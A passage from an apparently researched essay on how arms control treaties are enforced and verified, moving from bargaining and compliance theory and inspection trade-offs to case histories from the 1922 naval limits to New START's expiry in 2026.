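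Fearon's main historical case is the nuclear arms race of the 1950s. In June 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting enough in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that Dulles was holding out for better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista thought that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement Moscow might accept. Dulles's memo is consistent with both explanations. Monitoring was also an obstacle, because the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections.

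Fearon acknowledges that the model is weakened by allowing only two possible deals. When states can compromise between the two, some bargaining models predict that they will agree at once. He also warns against judging the obstacles to cooperation from the negotiations that took place. Governments rarely bargain seriously over deals they think they can't enforce, so a history of negotiations will make haggling look like a bigger problem than cheating.

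Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, sees a similar standoff today. Officials in Washington, Moscow and Beijing worry that if they look eager for arms control, the other side will demand concessions elsewhere. Some Russian officials, for instance, would want to save arms control as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine. He adds that leaders don't currently see the lack of an agreement as very harmful.

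### Do states keep their word, or do treaties ask for little?

Abram and Antonia Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally tend to comply with treaties and that scholars worry too much about deliberate cheating. In their view, a state need not sign a treaty that harms its interests. Once it has signed, its officials follow the rules because reopening every decision takes time and because they feel obliged to obey the law.

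They trace most breaches to three other causes. Treaty language is often ambiguous. Some governments lack the money, staff or expertise to do what they promised. And large social and economic changes take time, so a country may still be moving towards compliance. The remedy for such breaches is to clarify the rule, help the country or give it more time, and punishment would do little good.

Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Most of those that hadn't were developing countries. An expert group found that they did not know how to collect the figures, so threatening them would not have produced the data.

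Arms control is a harder case. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States complained for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes use the case to show that a treaty can survive a serious violation. But they also mention that the United States made progress on future arms agreements depend on settling the dispute. This was a penalty, and it was possible because the two countries dealt with each other repeatedly.

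Downs and colleagues object that a good record of compliance may show only that states choose easy promises. In their analogy, a school board member cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, counts the wrong notes at its concerts and finds no increase. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra has switched to easier music. The difficulty of the music corresponds to what they call a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Shallow treaties need little enforcement because states gain little by cheating on them.

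Many treaties seem to require little that governments would not have done anyway. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited American and Soviet missile launchers and bombers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, where the rules became much more demanding, governments also strengthened the penalties. Under the old trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block retaliation. The WTO, founded in 1995, automatically approves retaliation unless every member objects.

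They also point to breaches that ambiguity and incapacity cannot explain. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its declared size by 20% under the interwar naval limits, and European governments subsidised their farmers in ways they knew broke trade rules. Their American example is less convincing because it is the kind of dispute over wording that Chayes and Chayes describe. Two US aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, but Washington relied on a clause that allowed an extra 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack.

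Both sides can cite the rules against oil pollution from tankers as support. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. These tanks made discharges unnecessary, and inspectors could easily check for them. Owners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks were expensive. Better monitoring clearly helped, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. But Downs and colleagues note that a port could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would cost its owner about $20,000 a day.

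The measure of depth is crude because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues admit that some agreements of the late Cold War look deep and had no special enforcement provisions. They discount these agreements because the Soviet system was disappearing. That reason is less persuasive for the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, because the Soviet Union lasted another four years. But each side could have rebuilt its missiles if the other cheated, so the treaty did have some enforcement.

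The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Chayes and Chayes call the general tendency to comply an untestable working assumption, and say that widespread cheating usually means the bargain did not suit the parties. That is close to saying that successful treaties require what states are willing to give. The warning from Downs and colleagues matters more for an agreement that requires a large sacrifice from rivals. Even then, the injured side needs to find out whether a breach was deliberate before punishing it.

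### What a government can do about a breach

The mildest response is reciprocal withdrawal, in which the injured state stops keeping its own side of the agreement. International law allows a party to suspend a treaty, in whole or in part, after a serious breach by another. The threat is credible when the injured state would rather race than hold back alone, and when it can resume the forbidden activity quickly. Fearon cites the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, where either superpower could resume testing if the other did. Withdrawal works less well against pollution, because a state that resumes polluting harms every other country as well as the cheater.

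A government can also punish a state that cheats by taking away benefits such as aid, technology, military protection or the prospect of further agreements. The cheater has to want the benefit, and the government has to be able to withhold it without hurting itself too much. Chayes and Chayes report that American pressure in the 1970s ended plans in South Korea and Taiwan for plants that could have produced bomb material. Both relied on the United States for defence. The Soviet Union did not, although Washington could refuse to negotiate the next treaty with it.

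Automatic sanctions are meant to overcome states' reluctance to punish. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participating state could complain of serious non-compliance, and earlier United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto such a resolution, so Iran's supporters on the Council could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned the next month, but Russia and China rejected them as invalid. An automatic penalty is credible only if the cheater's main trading partners apply it. This mechanism is also hard to use against great powers, because there are usually no suspended sanctions against them to restore.

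New trade restrictions can do more damage, but they also hurt importers and exporters in the country that imposes them. They are most credible when the target depends on that country's market and can't easily buy or sell elsewhere. Detaining tankers met these conditions well, since a port lost little by holding one ship. Broad sanctions are much harder to organise, and Chayes and Chayes call sanctions costly and of doubtful effect. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders may prefer weak penalties in trade agreements because they expect to break the rules themselves when a powerful industry demands protection. Even the WTO's automatic approval can now be avoided, since a country that loses a case can appeal to a body that no longer hears appeals.

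Force is the most severe response to a breach and usually the least credible between great powers. The attacker has to be able to destroy what the breach produced without suffering more harm than it can accept. The Security Council made Iraq accept the destruction of its banned weapons programmes only after a coalition had defeated its army in 1991. A threat to bomb a nuclear power over a treaty breach is hard to believe unless the breach endangers the attacker's survival. The Soviet Union did not breach a treaty by placing missiles in Cuba in 1962, but it did alarm Washington. President Kennedy began with a naval quarantine and did not order an air strike.

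A government that can threaten only severe penalties may be unable to respond to a small breach. A rival can then exceed the limit a little at a time, and each step will look too minor to justify leaving the treaty or risking a war. Negotiators can reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on small penalties, such as extra inspections or a temporarily lower limit for the cheater.

### When governments change

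The formula treats a state as a single player with a steady view of the future, but the government that signs an agreement may not be the one that has to keep it. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a new government will abandon the agreement and start the race, whatever the other side has done. A cheater then has less future cooperation to lose. In the worked example, the chance of detection needed to sustain the agreement rises from 11% to about 23%. If the payoff from cheating is 20, the agreement no longer holds even if cheating is certain to be detected.

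Domestic approval can make an agreement harder to abandon. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so it usually needs support from some of the president's opponents. The president can make other international agreements with the authority of Congress or, less often, alone. The Senate approved the 1972 missile defence treaty and the 1987 missile treaty by huge majorities, and each lasted about thirty years before a president withdrew from it. The 2015 agreement with Iran never went to the Senate for approval as a treaty, and the next president withdrew from it within three years. These agreements differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

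A high bar for approval also means that many agreements never take effect. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine a new American arms control agreement that would not face significant opposition in Congress. Negotiations on the law of the sea lasted more than ten years before a new American administration rejected the result. A government without a strong legislature can approve or drop a treaty faster, but foreigners may find it harder to see a withdrawal coming.

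Once a treaty becomes part of domestic law, officials, companies and courts have to follow it, and a leader who wants to cheat needs the cooperation of more people. But a legislature can remove that obligation. Chayes and Chayes cite a 1972 ruling in which an American appeals court held that Congress may override a treaty and that the other branches can do nothing about it.

Domestic controls also reassure a rival only if it can see them working. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space while staying within the 1972 treaty. It set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each planned test against detailed rules. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied them conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and Moscow could not observe some of the design limits that made a test lawful, so it had to take Washington's word that the tests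 complied. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted similar Soviet tests.

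## How much must each side see, and what does it give away?

Agreements between rivals often have to let inspectors see enough to tell whether the other side is cheating, without showing them so much that they could learn how to attack it. The United States, for example, could have opened its laboratories to show the Soviet Union that its missile defence tests were lawful, but Soviet visitors would also have learned how the American defences worked.

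### How soon is soon enough?

During the arms talks of the 1970s, the United States required timely detection only of militarily significant violations, and called a treaty that met this test "adequately verifiable". According to Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, Reagan administration officials found this too lax. They thought Soviet cheating did political harm even when it made no military difference, and they called their stricter standard "effective verification". In practice the two standards were close. When the negotiator Paul Nitze defended the 1987 missile treaty before the Senate, he claimed high but not perfect confidence that the United States would detect any militarily useful force of banned missiles.

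The same checks work much better against a slow breach than a fast one. Suppose a check each month has a 20% chance of finding a forbidden project. If the project takes three years, as a battleship might, the chance of finding it before it is finished is over 99.9%. If it takes four months, like the AI training run described earlier, the chance is 59%. If the injured side needs two months to respond, only the first two checks on the four-month project leave enough time, and the chance of finding it in time falls to 36%.

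Woolf describes the final judgement about compliance as political rather than technical. According to the preface to a book on verification that Krass wrote at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, arguments about verification often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

### When no level of inspection works

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is rare because a rival allowed to check for cheating could use what it saw to win a war or an arms race. They think the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look around.

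Coe and Vaynman model two states in a dispute. Each year state A either offers state B a share of what they are disputing or starts a costly conflict. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and it can then work secretly on a new weapon. Without a deal, B arms because a stronger B can demand a larger share, and A either puts up with this or fights. Even though everyone knows B is arming, it also keeps inspectors out to avoid weakening its position in a conflict, according to the paper's appendix.

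In a deal, A offers B a better share and B agrees not to arm. Suppose the dispute is worth 1 a year, or 10 in total with the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. Conflict now would give A 5 and B 3 and destroy the other 2. With the new weapon B could get 8. A year of secret work costs B 0.1 and has a one-in-five chance of producing the weapon. The model implies that A can deter B only if

*d*[λ + *t*(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ *d*λ*G* − *k*.

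Here *d* is the discount factor, λ is the chance that a year's work succeeds, *k* is the cost of that work, and *t* is the chance that A detects work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, and *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than in a conflict without it. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating for a year. The left side is the most B can expect to lose, since A withdraws the reward if it catches B or if the weapon appears. With *S* at 2 and *G* at 5, *t* has to be at least 31%. If B had a 40% chance of finishing the weapon in a year, *t* would have to be at least 91%.

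If A's own satellites and spies can meet this requirement, the deal needs no inspectors. Suppose they detect only 20% of cheating, so B has to open some of its sites. B could still expel the inspectors and arm openly. To prevent this, the deal has to give B at least 3.9, which leaves at most 6.1 for A. A would get 5 from a conflict if it had learned nothing from inspections. If what it learns raises that figure above 6.1, A does better by starting a conflict than keeping the deal.

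If B's weapons plant stands alone in the countryside, inspections there raise the detection rate to 60% and A's payoff from conflict to 5.5, at B's expense. B then has slightly more to gain from the weapon, so deterrence requires a detection rate of 37%, but the deal still works. If the plant is inside B's main missile base, the same inspections might raise A's payoff from conflict to 7, and A would attack. Lighter inspections might raise it only to 6, which is safe enough for B, but they might also catch only 35% of cheating, less than the 43% that deterrence requires. If those are the only choices, there is no deal, though both states would gain from one.

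Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some level of inspection would always be enough, however tempting the weapon. They assume that B can make only a little progress before A has a chance to react. The earlier example did not assume this, which is why a large enough prize could defeat any inspection system there. If B had an even chance of finishing the weapon within a year, perfect inspections would not deter it in this example either. Their conclusion is therefore least reliable for breakout.

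### The inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, explains that the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the end of sanctions to disarmament. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, checked the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear one.

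*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, reports that in 1991 Saddam ordered his officials to destroy the weapons secretly and to declare only what the inspectors already knew about. They also destroyed many of the records, so Iraq could not later prove what it had got rid of. That September they tried to stop inspectors from leaving a site with documents on the nuclear weapons programme.

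In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had helped run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to the inspectors. The government quickly packed its remaining documents into boxes, put them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this was a genuine attempt to come clean. At the time it increased suspicion, because the documents showed how much Iraq had hidden.

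UNSCOM then investigated Iraq's concealment methods and asked to enter more military sites and presidential palaces. Iraq ended its cooperation in August 1998. According to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, UNSCOM and the IAEA had removed most of the banned capabilities by then. No inspectors worked in the country from the end of 1998 until late 2002. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found no banned weapons.

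Coe and Vaynman argue that no inspections in Iraq could have satisfied both sides. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Most senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

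*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on Iraqi doubts that the sanctions would ever end. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In March 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. The chapter finds that fear for the regime's safety explains more of Iraq's behaviour in the late 1990s, especially after 1998.

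Both motives were probably at work, but in 1991 Iraq was also protecting real secrets about its past programmes. Coe and Vaynman claim too much when they say that Iraq would have accepted inspections, and there would have been no war, if inspections had posed no danger to it. Their model assumes that A can promise a reward for compliance. Iraq had little reason to believe such a promise, and safer inspections would not have made it more believable.

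### The interwar powers and the superpowers

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship. Governments also discussed limits on armies and aircraft but never agreed on any. Airliners and their factories could quickly serve an air force, so France wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how poorly equipped Britain was to do so.

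Coe and Vaynman found the same worry on both sides in the Cold War. The CIA observed in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but reveal more American secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections, and at one Soviet factory a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

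Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though fear of inspections didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. Officials who don't want a treaty can also use the danger of spying as an excuse, which weakens the evidence. But officials voiced the fear in secret papers as well as in public, and in the 1980s both sides accepted inspections once they judged the risk to be small.

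### Why some technologies are easier to limit

Almost all military technology has civilian counterparts, but some of it is much easier to limit. Political scientists have traced part of the difference to two properties. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, a treaty needs more monitoring. The other is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. When it is in wide use, inspectors will see many things that have nothing to do with the treaty.

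The researchers sorted 24 weapon technologies by these properties. Some technologies changed over time, so there were 29 cases in all.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Agreements in both, with several ways to monitor them | 16 cases, including warships, tanks and aircraft. Many agreements, which relied on each side's own intelligence or on tightly limited visits |
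| **Military use hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear material and chemical weapons. Agreements in half of them, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. Almost no agreements |

The one agreement in the bottom right cell is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military activity, so governments could let inspectors in without revealing much about their armies.

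Satellites went from being among the easiest technologies to limit by agreement to among the hardest. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and companies were using satellites for many more purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a complete ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much.

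This research offers a second explanation for the missile limits of 1972. A proposed missile freeze had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better spy satellites. But Soviet missiles had also become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s they shared boosters and launch sites with the space programme, and by the end of the decade many were in their own silos. The two changes probably helped each other, since a sharper photograph is more useful when the objects in it look different.

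The sorting depends on the researchers' judgement, and two of the four cells contain only a few cases. The researchers expect AI to fall in the worst cell and suggest that states might do better to limit the use of such technologies than their possession.

### False alarms

Coe and Vaynman's main model leaves out false alarms, though they accept that these make deals harder to sustain.

Suppose a country has 500 sites and is cheating at one of them. A remote check catches cheating 90% of the time but wrongly flags 1% of honest sites. On average, it will raise 0.9 true alarms and about 5 false ones (1% of 499), so only about 15% of alarms are real. If the country isn't cheating at all, the check still has a 99% chance of flagging at least one site.

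The inspectors could run a second, equally accurate check on the sites that the first one flagged. If the two checks are independent, the guilty site will be flagged by both 81% of the time, as will an average of only 0.05 honest sites. About 94% of the sites flagged by both checks will then be guilty, but the chance of missing the guilty site rises from 10% to 19%.

The improvement depends on the two checks making independent mistakes. If both measure heat, an honest factory with a hot furnace may trigger both. If an honest site that triggered the first check has an even chance of triggering the second, only about 25% of double alarms are real. If the second check repeats the first one's mistakes, the figure stays at 15%. A photograph followed by a visit is therefore usually better than two photographs.

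The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how much cheating there is. If the country were cheating at ten sites instead of one, about 65% of single alarms would be real. Two governments that trust the country to different degrees can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same alarm is real.

### Ways to reveal less

Negotiators can take inspections into account when choosing what to limit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. The plants that make the material are large and few, whereas work on the bombs themselves could go on at almost any military base. In their view, this explains why the 2015 agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

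When inspectors have to enter a sensitive site, the two sides can use managed access, in which the host may cover equipment, switch off screens or keep inspectors out of certain rooms. In return, the host has to answer their questions another way, such as by letting them pick a few rooms at random to inspect. This protects secrets unrelated to the agreement, but a cheater can abuse it to hide violations. It also can't help when inspectors need to know the secret itself, such as the location of a base.

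An instrument that shows only a yes-or-no result reveals less than a human visitor would see. For example, a detector could take detailed measurements of a warhead behind an "information barrier", hardware and software that compare the measurements with a stored pattern and show only a green or red light. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article on arms control technology, also describes "zero-knowledge" methods, which confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics.

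Both sides have to trust such an instrument. The host may suspect it is secretly recording everything, and the inspectors may suspect the host has rigged it to show compliance. According to the article, the inspecting side must be able to prove what its equipment collects, which can mean revealing how the equipment works. The two sides can design the instrument together and build several identical copies. The inspectors then choose one copy at random for use and another to take home and dismantle. This makes it hard to hide a fault, but very complex chips and software are difficult to check even when taken apart.

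A neutral body could do the inspecting and report only whether a state is complying. But each side would have to believe that the body was impartial and free of the other side's spies, which is harder after UNSCOM.

If the host first declares what it has and where, inspectors can check a random sample of the declarations at short notice instead of visiting every site, as the United States and Russia did with their missiles. If inspectors visit 50 of 500 declared sites and always recognise cheating when they see it, they have a 10% chance of catching a country that cheats at one site, but an 88% chance if the cheating requires 20 sites. Sampling is much better at catching large violations than small ones. To find sites missing from the list, the other side still needs satellites, spies or a right to visit undeclared places.

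## How have great powers checked each other's arsenals?

The main naval powers limited their battleships in 1922, but none of them let foreign inspectors into its shipyards. By 1988 American inspectors were living beside a Soviet missile factory. Since 2023 the United States and Russia have gone back to watching each other mainly from a distance. The treaties of this period used most of the methods described above, sometimes between governments on good terms and sometimes between open enemies.

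### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships when they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. The treaty capped the total weight of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons for the United States and for Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also limited new ones to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns and, with a few exceptions, barred the countries from starting any for ten years. The three biggest navies scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half-built. In 1924 the US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington* in target practice.

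Each government had to tell the others when it began a new battleship and how big the ship would be. Otherwise they relied on outside observers such as naval attachés, the officers posted to embassies abroad, who could count ships but had no way to weigh them. This helped Japan build cruisers such as the *Atago* well above their declared size. Japan also designed ships so that it could fit bigger guns once the limits ended. After a treaty signed in London in 1930 limited its fleet of cruisers with eight-inch guns, it built four *Mogami*-class cruisers with six-inch guns. It replaced these with eight-inch guns in 1939 and 1940, when it was no longer bound by any treaty.

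The other powers did little about Japan's overweight ships. The US Congress did not even authorise a fleet up to the American limits until 1934. The treaty ended over the ratio, which Japan's naval leaders had come to find intolerable. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 and walked out of the next naval conference when the others refused it equality.

In November 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which weighed more than 60,000 tons, and hid the work behind screens. Early in 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked whether Japan was building ships over 35,000 tons. Japan would not say, so they raised their own limit to 45,000, still far below the *Yamato*'s real size. But the ship entered service only in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. That gave its rivals time to build ships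 of their own, which they would not have had if the weapon had been quicker to build.

### SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences, so that neither side would need ever more missiles to get through them. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors at each, and the two governments reduced the limit to one site in 1974. The other agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate ceilings for submarines. Satellites could count missile silos but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I did not limit warheads, and both sides went on to fit more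 warheads to each missile.

Each side checked the other with its "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own remote instruments, such as satellites and radars. Both promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or hide their forces from them. This was a change for the Soviet Union, which had shot down an American spy plane in 1960. But Woolf points out that the agreements did not specify which activities counted as impeding the other side's view.

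The two sides took complaints to a Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private in Geneva. In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was digging extra silos of a new design, which would have broken the freeze if they were for missiles. Soviet delegates said the silos were underground control posts, and the Americans agreed after further observation. The Soviet Union complained about large shelters that the Americans had put over Minuteman missile silos during construction. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, but it made them smaller in 1977.

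The Soviet breach of the ABM Treaty at Krasnoyarsk, described earlier, was too serious for the commission to settle. American satellites spotted the radar there in mid-1983, years after work had begun, although its buildings were enormous. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration called it "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 and a definite one a year later. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let a group of American congressmen walk round the site, which was still far from finished, and the next month it stopped construction. The radar was holding up the next treaty on long-range missiles when the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it in September 1989. In October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had broken the ABM Treaty.

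The United States could wait six years because the radar could not protect anyone until it was finished. The ABM Treaty outlasted the Soviet Union and ended because the United States withdrew, not because of a breach. President George W. Bush wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, so he gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty lapsed the following June.

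### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty let each country remove the nuclear warheads first and keep them.

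A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because a single banned missile found after the deadline is a breach. Factories were harder to check. A plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much the same. Up to 30 American inspectors lived there and checked every departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile. A Soviet team did the same at a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could also visit other sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first and later 10. The ban had no end date, but these inspection rights expired in 2001.

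The United States therefore had no right to inspect anything when it began to suspect a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. It raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014, but explained its evidence only in late 2018. According to American officials, Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, a test the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then flown the missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a banned range.

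Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed the missile's launch canister to foreign officers, but the United States did not attend because nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its canister. Russia in turn complained that launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied.

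The United States put trade restrictions on two Russian companies in 2017 and began research on its own missile. In February 2019, with the support of its NATO allies, it gave six months' notice that it would leave the INF Treaty, which ended on 2 August. President Trump also complained that the treaty had never bound China. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family as those in Romania. The test made Russia's charge about the Romanian launchers harder to dismiss, though it did not prove it. Russia said it would not be the first to deploy such missiles, but dropped that promise in August 2025.

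### START I and New START

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) was signed in July 1991 and ran from December 1994 to December 2009. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, counted by agreed rules. New START took effect on 5 February 2011 and lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Woolf's comparison shows how the checks changed:

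| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-notice visits each year** | 28: 15 to check declared numbers and suspect sites, 10 to count warheads on a missile, 3 to former sites | 18: 10 at bases, which combined both kinds of count, and 8 at storage, repair, test and former sites |
| **Russian sites open to inspection** | About 60 | About 34 |
| **Monitors at the missile factory gate** | Yes | No |
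| **Visits after mobile missiles return from exercises** | Yes | No |
| **Sharing of data from missile test flights** | Nearly all tests | Up to five tests a year |

Mobile missiles worried the Americans most because trucks and trains can hide them. Under START I, monitors counted the missiles as they left the factory, and each missile had a serial number. Russia had to announce any move between bases, and after an exercise inspectors could check that the same missiles had returned. New START gave serial numbers to all missiles and heavy bombers but dropped the factory monitors. Critics objected that the United States would no longer have its own count and would be checking serial numbers that Russia supplied. American officials replied that Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, so a hidden stock was less likely.

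New START also required each side to declare how many warheads were on every individual missile. Inspectors at a base picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but had to cover each one separately so that inspectors could still count them. Under START I, Russian covers had sometimes made the count hard to confirm. Ten visits a year could not establish the total number of warheads, but like the random sampling of sites described earlier, they made large-scale cheating risky.

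Baker finds no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START I and New START. That is a good record, though it would not include undetected breaches. American intelligence, not an inspector, also detected the violation involving Russia's 9M729 missile.

### How New START ended

In the first year each side used all 18 of its inspections, according to the State Department. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about the movement and status of their weapons. They had agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, saying that Western travel and visa restrictions were keeping its inspectors out of the United States.

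In January 2023 the United States found Russia in violation of the treaty for the first time, for refusing inspections and a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads the previous September, one below the limit, but the Arms Control Association reports that without inspections Washington could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022. American officials thought Russia was probably within the limit at the end of the year, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they did not consider any earlier excess militarily significant.

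President Putin suspended Russia's participation that February but promised to keep to the limits. He said that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The United States called the suspension invalid and responded by stopping most of its own notices and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. The State Department (2023) said it would still announce missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989. Both sides went back to relying on their own intelligence, which was good enough to rule out a big breach. In January 2025 the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia was probably close to the limit on deployed warheads, according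 to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

New START allowed only one extension, which the two sides had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russian and American officials also discussed a six-month informal understanding, which only Moscow confirmed.

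No binding limit has applied to either arsenal since. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. The American government has made no matching promise and says it wants a better treaty that covers Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. In March it announced a review of its nuclear forces that is considering a larger and more varied arsenal, according to a *Foreign Affairs* article summarised by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul in *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*.

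The United States and Russia both have warheads in storage that they could put on existing missiles fairly quickly. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*, fears that each will load hundreds because it suspects the other of doing so. This is the assurance game from the first payoff tables, without the inspections that once reassured both sides. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for Washington, told a Senate committee that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States started such a race.

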